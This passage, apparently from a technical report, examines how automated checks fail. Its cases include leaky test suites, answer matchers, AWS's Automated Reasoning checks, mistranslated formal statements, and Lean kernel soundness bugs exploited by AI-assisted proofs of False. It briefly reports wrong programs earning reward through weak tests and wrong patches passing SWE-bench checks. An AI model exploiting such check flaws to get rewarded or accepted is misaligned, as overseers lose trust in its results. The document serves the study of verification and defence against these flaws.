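The fall in scores shows that the original tests accepted wrong programs, but it is not a false accept rate, because it also depends on how many wrong programs each model wrote. Liu and colleagues also selected a subset averaging 16 tests per task that was almost as effective as the full set, so the choice of tests can matter more than their number. Even 764 tests only partly check a function with an unlimited range of inputs. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions, so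 a correct program could fail.

A stricter test suite is an imperfect measure of a weaker suite's errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks with about three original tests per task, and a later extension with about 105. During training of a small model, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang inspected all of them and could confirm only 47.57% as wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In two other model families, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%. Counting every disagreement between the suites as a false accept would thus have given roughly twice the number of confirmed errors. Some errors may also have escaped both suites, which would make the count too low.

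Gupta and Joshi report that, for samples from a model before training, the original tests on the same benchmark accept 15.30% of those that the extended tests reject. Some of these are probably correct programs that the extended tests wrongly reject.

Zhang also stresses that these mistakes are persistent. A suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so rerunning the tests gives no protection. In reinforcement learning, the same wrong program therefore keeps earning a reward, whereas random reward errors tend to average out over many attempts.

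Zhang also cites the audit behind the attack on SWE-bench Verified described earlier, which found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on at least 25% of tasks in a second benchmark. These are shares of tasks, not false accept rates, so they do not measure how often ordinary mistakes are accepted. Adding tests can also cause correct solutions to be rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote new tests to repair weak suites in that audit, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

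### Answer matchers

Even with an answer key, a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem has to decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four of these answer matchers by rewriting the reference answers. Some rewrites could not change the meaning, so every rejection was certainly a mistake, while others did change it, so every acceptance was a mistake. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts.

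The four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two of them were configurations of the same software library, yet disagreed on 49.9% of the answer pairs. For that library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and adding a full stop to a correct answer could be enough to get it rejected.

One of the four is the matcher mentioned earlier that accepts off-by-one answers from 10,000 upwards. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most 0.01%, and at 10,000 that tolerance is 1. Xin found that it rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more, so it accepted 16.0% overall. That rate mostly reflects the mixture of answers in the audit, because the matcher is repeatable and its verdict on an off-by-one error depends only on the size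 of the correct answer.

The other three matchers rejected every off-by-one answer, but that does not prove them sound, because the audit tried only certain kinds of wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based matchers have a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics problems. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so the residual error was at most 1% on the answers in those studies. This is a good record, but it does not bound the error on other data.

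A matcher may also crash or run out of time. The one that accepted off-by-one answers returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites. Xin reports such failures separately, because otherwise a matcher that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false accept rate of zero. The effect of a crash depends on the surrounding system. LeanGuard denies a call when a relevant rule fails to evaluate. If a system instead lets outputs through after a crash, every crash on a wrong output becomes a false accept.

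### BEAVER: certain bounds on a probability

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a deterministic program whose results are sound but concern a probability. The program examines a language model before release. For a given prompt, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's response will have a required property, such as containing no private email address.

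A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most likely unfinished one. When a response is complete, a separate checker, called the oracle, decides whether it has the property. Suppose the responses that have passed so far account for 60% of the probability, those that have failed for 25%, and unfinished ones for 15%. The probability that a response passes is then certainly between 60% and 75%, since the unfinished responses might all fail or all pass. Checking more responses narrows the range, which is still valid if BEAVER stops early.

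These bounds have no sampling error and need no confidence level. In tests on five models, a prompt counted as risky if it had less than a 90% chance of an acceptable response. BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that samples responses.

But the bounds only concern what the oracle accepts. Wadhwa and colleagues require the oracle to be deterministic and to read nothing but the response, and they allow a trained classifier or a language model judge if it always gives the same verdict. In other words, they require repeatability and leave soundness to whoever chooses the oracle. Their three experiments differ in just this respect:

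- For privacy, the oracle looks for any of 3,294 known email addresses in the response. This is an exact check for those addresses, so the bounds really do limit the probability of leaking one of them.
- For computer code, it looks for patterns that indicate insecure programming. This is a partial check, because insecure code may match none of the patterns.
- For toxicity, it uses Detoxify, a trained classifier, and counts a response as toxic if the score reaches 0.5. The bounds limit how often Detoxify flags the model's responses. A claim about how often the responses really are toxic is model-based, and it also needs a bound on Detoxify's errors.

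For example, the average bounds on the probability of a harmless response were 68.4% and 90.8% for Qwen3-4B on the toxicity prompts. If Detoxify misses some toxic responses, the true probability may be below 68.4%, and further calculation would not reveal this.

Whether a check is exact, bounded-error or model-based depends on what judges the responses. BEAVER uses probabilities from the model under examination, but that alone does not make it model-based, because those probabilities are what it checks, just as a test suite checks a program.

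A claim can also change class when it is extended from single prompts to a population. To describe a population of adversarial prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to a random sample of 300 per task. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy population are risky. The result for each prompt is certain, but the population estimate has a confidence level because it is based on a sample. All these results assume that the models sample responses at temperature 1, with a limit of 16 or 32 tokens depending on the task.

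### Five questions that classify a check

The questions below apply to any check and should be asked in order. If an output must pass several checks, each needs its own classification, and an accepted output has all their guarantees. If passing any one of them is enough, the guarantee is no better than that of the weakest check.

1. What exactly does acceptance claim? Write the property down as a specification. If nobody can state it precisely, as with "this summary is fair", no check of it can be exact or have a proved error limit, though a check of some narrower property might.
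2. Does a trained model's output affect the verdict at any step? This includes a model that extracts the answer, translates the claim or judges the result. It does not include a model that merely produced the output, or a proof that the check then examines in full. If a model wrote fixed rules or tests in advance, treat them as part of the specification and have people review them. If the answer is yes, the check is model-based, and its error has to be measured.
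3. Is there a proof that the check accepts no wrong output at all? If so, it is exact, like a proof kernel or a test suite that covers every possible input. A long record without mistakes is not such a proof, and a single wrong acceptance shows that the proof, the program or something else in the trusted base is at fault.
4. Does the check make random choices, with a proved limit on the probability of accepting each wrong output? If so, it is a bounded-error check, provided that the choices are fresh and hidden from the generator. A single wrong acceptance does not refute the limit, because the limit allows for rare ones. If the proof takes some quantity as given, such as a reviewer's error rate, the limit is only as reliable as the evidence for that quantity.
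5. Does the check follow fixed rules without either kind of proof? Then it is a partial check, like most test suites and answer matchers. Its error has to be measured on outputs like those it will face in use, and repeating it on the same output will normally just repeat the verdict.

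## Exact checking of a statement that a model translated

A solver can only decide questions written in formal logic, but most claims people want to check are in ordinary language. In autoformalization, a language model translates the claim into logic, and an exact solver or proof kernel then decides the formal version. The decision is sound for the formula, but the formula may not match the claim. For example, if a policy gives a discount to people aged 65 or over and the model writes "over 65", the verdict can be wrong for someone who is exactly 65. Because the verdict depends on a trained model's output, the whole process is a model-based check, and its error bound has to include translation errors.

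A mistranslation causes a false accept when it makes a wrong claim provable. Other mistranslations make a correct claim unprovable, so the check rejects a correct output, or leave the verdict unchanged. False accepts can still be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. Its precision is 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

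### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a check of this kind to companies whose chatbots answer questions about rules, such as refund policies or insurance eligibility. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes two separate translations:

1. The customer uploads a document containing the rules. Language models extract a set of variables and logical rules from it, which AWS calls a policy. The customer reviews and tests the policy, then saves a fixed version.
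2. Each time the chatbot answers a question, foundation models (large general-purpose models) translate the question and answer into the policy's variables.
3. A solver compares this translation with the rules. The result is VALID if the answer follows from them and INVALID if it contradicts them. If the answer could be true or false depending on facts nobody has stated, the result is "satisfiable".

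The service reports the result but doesn't block anything, so the customer's own software decides what to do with a rejected answer.

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) presented the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. In an undated version of the paper with the same title, An, Bayless and colleagues give an example in which a chatbot answers a question about park admission. Admission costs $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the admission with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

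Without credits, the senior would pay $35.75, which is too much. With $15 of credits, the smaller discount raises the admission to about $38.13, but the credits cost only $9, so the total after tax is about $35.34 and the senior can get in. The solver finds this case and returns "satisfiable", so the chatbot's answer does not pass the check. An and colleagues also tried two Claude models as judges, and both wrongly approved the answer.

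A solver is good at finding such combinations, but only among the rules it receives. If the extraction had omitted the rule about credits, $35.75 would have been the only possible price, and the solver would have proved the chatbot's wrong answer.

According to AWS's documentation, accuracy depends on how well the models translate ordinary language, and a VALID result covers only what the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the translation loses the word "fake", and the check may return VALID because the conclusion follows from the translated premise.

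### What "up to 99% accuracy" measures

The announcements make stronger claims. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "provable assurance" and "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in the same sentence. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats both claims and contrasts the product with probabilistic testing. These claims conflict if they describe the same thing, because a check that proved every accepted answer correct wouldn't need an accuracy figure for the answers it accepts. The percentage has to cover the whole chain, including the model's translation, while "provable" refers to the solver's step.

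Taken literally, AWS's figure of up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses is the share of correct responses that the check recognises. A check that accepted everything would score 100% on this measure, so the false accept rate cannot be calculated from it. If AWS instead means the share of all verdicts that are right, the figure combines false accepts with false rejects, and separating them requires further data. "Up to" also makes the figure a best case.

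An and colleagues report enough data to calculate the missing rates. They used 391 questions and answers about 59 documents from ConditionalQA, a public dataset in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. To create wrong answers, they removed conditions, reversed claims or merged contradictory ones. The test set had 377 valid items and 186 invalid ones, and they ran each item three times, for 1,689 decisions. Language models extracted the policies, and nobody corrected the extracted policies. Three models translated each answer, and the check approved it only if all three translations supported the same claim.

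The check approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. These counts give four quite different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Soundness" as An and colleagues define it | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| False accept rate | 10/558 | 1.8% |
| Residual error | 10/179 | 5.6% |
| False reject rate | 962/1,131 | 85.1% |

This "soundness" is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, so it is a rate, unlike the soundness of a proof kernel. An and colleagues chose it because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely a request is to get a wrong approval. A check that approved nothing would score 100%, so they also report the share of valid answers approved, which was 14.9%. Someone reading an approved answer needs the residual error, which was 5.6% on this mixture of items. With the same error rates, it would be about 1.3% if a tenth of the answers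 checked were wrong and about 10.7% if half were.

When three calls to a plain language model judge all had to approve an answer, the judge accepted 5.4% of wrong answers and 32.4% of valid ones, leaving a residual error of 7.6%. The chain's false accept rate was a third of the judge's, but much of that reduction came from accepting fewer than half as many valid answers. By these figures, the judge cut the odds of error about sixfold and the chain about eightfold.

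The test also has limits. The ten wrong approvals across the three runs may come from as few as four items. An and colleagues acknowledge that answers altered by fixed rules may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes. Most of the researchers work for AWS, and their altered dataset isn't public.

Correcting the policy by hand seems to help. In a case study of an airline's refund rules, the check approved 2 of 18 wrong answers before people revised the policy and none afterwards, while the share of valid answers it approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The revision took several hours, partly because the document was ambiguous about, for example, whether passengers who travelled despite a five-hour delay could claim a refund. However, a check that approves 10% of wrong answers would still approve none of 18 about 15% of the time, and the revisers had run some of the tests while they worked.

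AWS also suggests returning the solver's findings to the chatbot so that it can revise a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The experiment did not count errors among the approved answers, and retrying until a check accepts can raise the residual error, as explained earlier. A separate experiment included 14 questions that could not be answered from the source documents. After up to ten revisions, the check approved an answer to one of these questions, the three-call judge approved answers to nine, and each of three other methods approved answers to all 14.

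### Errors in formal mathematical statements

Mathematics provides the best evidence on translation errors, because anyone can compare the formal statements in public collections with the original problems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test theorem-proving models. Their automated tools produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of these collections, which contain 10,318 problems in total.

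These findings don't show that nearly half the problems are wrong, because many problems appear in several versions, one problem can trigger several findings, and most findings are warnings about a risky pattern. For example, 1,518 warnings concern a division where the tool could not prove that the divisor is nonzero. When a language model reread the warnings for one collection, it dismissed 35% of them. The most reliable count is the 398 findings for which the tools proved the fault. Half of these, 199, are axioms in one collection, ProverBench. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model can "prove" such a problem by citing the axiom.

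The faults that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe include:

- Missing parts. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, but the formal version contains only the inequality.
- Different arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A formal statement that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false, since a = 2 and b = 3 give 3.
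- Impossible conditions. One formal problem assumed something that could never be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem had a trivial proof that revealed nothing about the original problem.
- Errors in the source. A ProverBench problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. But x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation and makes the left side √3, which isn't a power of 2 + √3. The problem has x and u the wrong way round, so even a perfect translation would be false.

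These faults can lower or raise scores. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with proven faults, because the statements were unprovable. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On another collection, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the scores. Only weak statements cause false accepts, since a false statement has no valid proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also cite Problem 124 from a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system called Aristotle proved a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

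Some projects have checked every statement in a collection, which gives an error rate for the whole collection. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (32%) in ProofNet, a collection of university-level problems. Careful human translation also leaves errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that people translated and reviewed by hand. Language models then searched for errors, and the team confirmed mistakes in 11 of the translations (22%). In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

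### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning the equations give an infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof by one of its AI systems that this can happen, and included a formal version in Lean. Critics have raised two objections, neither of which depends on a fault in Lean's kernel.

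OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof adds an external force to the fluid. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, a September 2026 article by Howlett in Scientific American, reports that option C of the official problem statement allows such a force, but most experts had in mind a fluid without one. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without a highly contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the more important problem remains open.

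This is a failure of premise 4, that the specification states what the user needs. A mathematician wrote the official statement in 2000, so the error did not come from a model's translation. The proof appears to solve the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it. If the user needs to know whether an unforced fluid can blow up, the proof does not establish that, and checking it again would make no difference.

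*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the Lean code with OpenAI's written proof and argues that they differ. The Lean theorem closest to Lemma 8.6 of the written proof proves a weaker estimate than the lemma states. This need not affect the final result, because if the kernel accepts the final theorem, that theorem follows from the lemmas Lean checked, including the weaker one. But Lean has not checked the written lemma, so anyone who relies on the written argument still needs a mathematician to read it. OpenAI describes the code as a formalization of the papers' results, which is a narrower claim than having checked every step of the text.

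### Ways to catch a wrong translation

Comparing several translations is the most common remedy. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. A solver tested whether the versions were equivalent and found disagreements for 12 requirements. In one example, the translations of a temperature range differed on whether it included its endpoints, 33°C and 40°C. The solver can report the exact case where translations differ, so an engineer knows what to clarify. In AWS's check, requiring agreement among three translations reduced the false accept rate from 4.8% to 1.8%. It also excluded many valid answers, so the residual error fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%.

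As with a judge's repeated votes, agreement between translations does not prove that they are right. Reported accuracy may also leave out the hardest cases. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) compares formulas from several generators and reports accuracies of 96.4% and 100% on two datasets, but only after removing 48.43% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes a round-trip test. A model translates the text into logic, the logic back into text, and the new text into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, at least one step went wrong. The test needs no answer key, but it can miss errors. If the first step turns "65 or over" into "over 65", an accurate back-translation reads "over 65", the last step produces the same formula,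 and the test passes. To catch this error, someone has to compare the new text with the original.

A trained judge can compare the formula directly with the text. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, trained one to detect wrong translations that produce the same solver verdict as the right one. For example, reversing "greater than" may leave a set of conditions satisfiable, so the verdict does not reveal the error. They measured the judge by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct translation scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing gives 0.5. The judge reached 0.961 on 950 translations, compared with 0.863 for agreement among five samples. On another set of 488, it reached 0.950, compared with 0.578 for round-trip translation.

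The judge's errors also need a bound. An AUROC does not give a false accept rate, which depends on the score required to pass. Singh and colleagues also define "correct" as equivalent to a reference formula, so the judge could learn any mistakes in the references.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) limits which of the model's errors can do harm. Consider the rule "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One formula requires any valid credentials, a stricter one requires both sides to present certificates, and a third adds a signed token that authorises payments. A solver arranges these formulas from strictest to loosest in an "entailment graph". The search starts from a formula strict enough to satisfy the rule. At each step towards a looser formula, a language model judges whether the extra requests that formula would allow still satisfy the rule. Only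 a wrong "yes" can let a violation through, because a wrong "no" ends the search early and leaves a formula that is stricter than necessary.

Acar and Goldweber prove that the chosen formula is safe to enforce if the model never gives a wrong "yes". In 20 cases that experts judged, every chosen formula was safe, whereas a majority vote among translations chose an unsafe one in 25% of cases. They then tested 152 more statements, used a language model to flag suspicious results, inspected the flagged ones by hand and found three unsafe formulas. The theorem implies that the model gave at least one wrong "yes" in each of those three cases. There may be more unsafe formulas among the unflagged results, which nobody inspected.

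### When human review is enough

Human review works best on a short theorem with a long proof. The proof may run to thousands of lines, but readers only have to compare the final statement, and any definitions it uses, with the original once. The kernel checks the proof, so if the statement matches the original, the whole check is close to exact.

The 22% error rate in the Annals translations shows that one careful reading may not be enough. Further checks can target likely errors. The ProofNet team searched for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and ran a theorem prover on the statements to see whether any of its proofs exploited a flaw in them. Language models can also flag possible errors. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors in a set of 92 problems, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so people had to make the final decision.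 No one reported further errors in the Annals collection after its statements were corrected and released.

Software may require reviewing more than one translated statement. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow that translates a program, the property it should have and the documentation of its surroundings into a formal language. The paper warns against treating the result as end-to-end verification, because not all of these translations are proven correct. Reviewing only the property would miss errors in the translated program.

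Human review is much less practical when every output needs a new translation. Suppose a chatbot gives 5,000 answers a day and AWS's check performs as it did in An and colleagues' test. The check would approve about 530 answers, about 30 of them wrongly. Reviewing only the translations of approved answers, at two minutes each, would take nearly 18 hours a day, and a reviewer who knows the policy could probably check those answers directly in that time. The company can review the extracted rules once and reuse them, as in the airline case study, but this doesn't remove errors in translating the answers.

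Some systems can avoid translating each output. The tool calls that LeanGuard checks are already structured data, so people only had to review its 45 rules in advance. A chatbot that fills out a form with fixed fields, such as the customer's age and the refund amount, could have those fields checked the same way. The customer would then have to receive the contents of the form, because free text that a model wrote from it could contain a new error.

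## Faults in the exact checker itself

Reviewing a theorem statement makes a check close to exact only if the kernel that checks the proof has no bug that would make it accept an invalid one. This is premise 3, that the running program carries out the sound procedure. Such a bug is called a soundness bug. The worst ones allow a proof of False, a statement that can never be true. Every statement follows from False, so one such proof is enough to "prove" any theorem.

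### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a certain procedure, starting from any positive whole number, eventually gives 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) by Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix one hour later.

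The kernel had skipped a type check. A user-defined data type in Lean can nest one type inside another, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel converts a nested definition into a simpler one and checks that. If a type had a parameter that did not appear in its contents, the parameter disappeared in the conversion, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does check this, but the disproof bypassed it by sending the definition straight to the kernel.

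Nanoda did make that check, but an unrelated bug meant it did not verify the type name in expressions that extract one field from a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The disproof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in a place that Lean's kernel did not check, so it passed both checkers even though their bugs were different. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs were discovered because models strong enough to find them had become available.

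De Moura classified the Lean fault as an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. He concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the disproof needed a separate bug in each kernel, but that users need current versions of both. His conclusion is fair, but if someone had built the same disproof two weeks earlier, up-to-date versions of both kernels would probably have accepted it. Another checker, lean4lean, offered no protection because its code for these types is ported from the official kernel and has the same bug.

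Lean version 4.32.2 (2026) contains the fix, and Lean's notes on the release advise anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, promised more testing and more independent kernels.

### Other bugs found with AI in 2026

The Collatz case was one of several. Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026) announced a repair for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, people working with Claude found seven kernel bugs. Machine Logic's post on the Collatz case, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

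Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 (2026) list five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz one. They fall into two groups:

- Three matter only if a hostile program runs alongside the kernel. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and these have cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted anyway.
- Two, including the Collatz bug, survive when Lean exports the proof as plain data and a separate process checks it. Users need another kernel, such as nanoda, to guard against these.

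Version 4.34.0 followed in September. Lean's notes on that version (2026) describe three more ways to prove False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported after using the company's internal models:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons between expressions and drew further conclusions from them. Whether it treated two expressions as equal could therefore depend on what it had compared before. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this bug, and nanoda rejected both.
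- When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and so skipped a safeguard. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well.
- A counter in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for the kernel, could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Kernels that don't use this runtime were not affected.

Lean's developers also began to require a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead Lean to unsound results. The trusted base therefore includes the runtime, the arithmetic library and the code that makes the kernel fast, as well as the few hundred lines that state the rules of the logic.

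All three September bugs require a deliberately constructed input. Ordinary Lean code is very unlikely to trigger them, so they could go unnoticed through years of use. A checker's clean record therefore depends partly on how hard people have tried to break it.

### A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

The way a proof is written can also enlarge the trusted base. Lean's kernel normally computes by applying logical definitions step by step, which is slow. For heavy calculations, users can choose native evaluation, in which Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and takes the result as an axiom. The proof then depends on the compiler and all the compiled code the calculation uses.

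In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits describes a fault it found while testing a code review tool with GPT-5.6. A function for extracting part of a text behaved in two different ways. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, its logical definition gives an empty piece, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used both results to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines, compared with 13 million lines for Anthropic's genuine formalization.

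Trail of Bits stresses that this isn't a kernel bug. The kernel correctly derived the theorem from the axioms it received, one of which was false. Lean's editor showed the usual check marks next to the proof, so a user who looked only at those would have had no warning. Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms revealed the problem by showing an extra axiom from native evaluation next to the three standard ones. Reading that list takes seconds and should be part of any check of an untrusted proof.

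### What additional kernels can and cannot catch

A second kernel helps when it is written independently, preferably in another language and with another runtime. With the 2026 bugs, for example, Nanoda caught both exploits of the stored comparisons but had the same fault in its test for propositions. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug, but Lean's developers believe it did not have the proposition bug.

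The Lean Kernel Arena runs many checkers on the same collection of good and bad proofs. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* gives the results for a proof of False based on the stored comparisons. The current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject it, but version 4.28.0 of the official kernel, rpylean and nyaya accept it. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Arena. A checker that borrows code from another may inherit its bugs, so these do not amount to 36 independent checks. The Arena is more useful for showing which versions still have a known fault, though it can only test for faults that someone has already found.

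Comparator solves a different problem, in which a proof is valid but proves the wrong statement. Someone other than the prover writes the intended statement, without a proof, in a short "challenge" file. The tool then compares this statement with the theorem that the submitted file proves, checks which axioms the proof uses, and runs kernels on exported copies of the files. The exported copies are plain data, so hidden programs in the submission cannot interfere. Comparator does not correct faults in the kernels it runs, and the Collatz bug could be exploited through Comparator.

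A more ambitious remedy is to prove that a checker is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean added two such checkers in October. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but not mistakes in the compiler and runtime that con-leche depends on. The second checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug, so using both checkers gives some protection against bugs in either compiler.

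This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checks con-leche's soundness proof, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But the proof is a fixed document that other kernels can also check, and a mistake in it would do harm only if it concealed a real fault in con-leche.

### How mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge put the full proof at more than 250,000 pages (Engadget, *Anthropic employee claims to have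 proven the most famous math problem*), so confidence in it rests almost entirely on software.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to such claims in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He argued that AI-generated Lean code is strong evidence only after further tests, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* summarises his four questions: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

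The statement was the easiest part to check because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a one-line definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, written by someone other than Alpöge. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks on the other questions. The table gives the main results as of the evening of 20 November (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

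| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | Broken or missing parts | No errors |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Altered definitions | Identical |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Hidden assumptions, native evaluation | Only the three standard axioms |
| Compare the theorems with a separate challenge file | Proof of a different statement | All five match |
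| Run Lean's own kernel on every module | Invalid steps | Accepted |
| Run nanoda on the full exported proof | Bugs in Lean's kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Run the newest con-leche on the exported proof | Programming mistakes in the other kernels | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Run lean4lean on every module | Bugs in Lean's kernel that it does not share | Accepted |

Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. The slightly older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one data type that the proof uses. Sutherland correctly records these results as "not a rejection", but they aren't acceptances either.

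The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof. They reported that dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file, and that Lean's official kernel and con-ron were among the checkers that had accepted it. The official kernel is much slower than con-leche, and Sutherland's own run of it on the export had not finished by 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report. The two accounts may describe different runs, but the discrepancy matters little for the result because the official kernel had already accepted every module separately.

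unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's million-dollar prize requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods, but mathematicians are only beginning to understand the argument.

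A fault could still remain, but all these checkers would have to share it, or the proof would have to exploit a different fault in each. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof is right, according to Engadget. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka. Both figures describe doubt about a single proof, which is either valid or not, so neither is an error rate. Safety engineers have worked out how to use this kind of doubt in a calculation.

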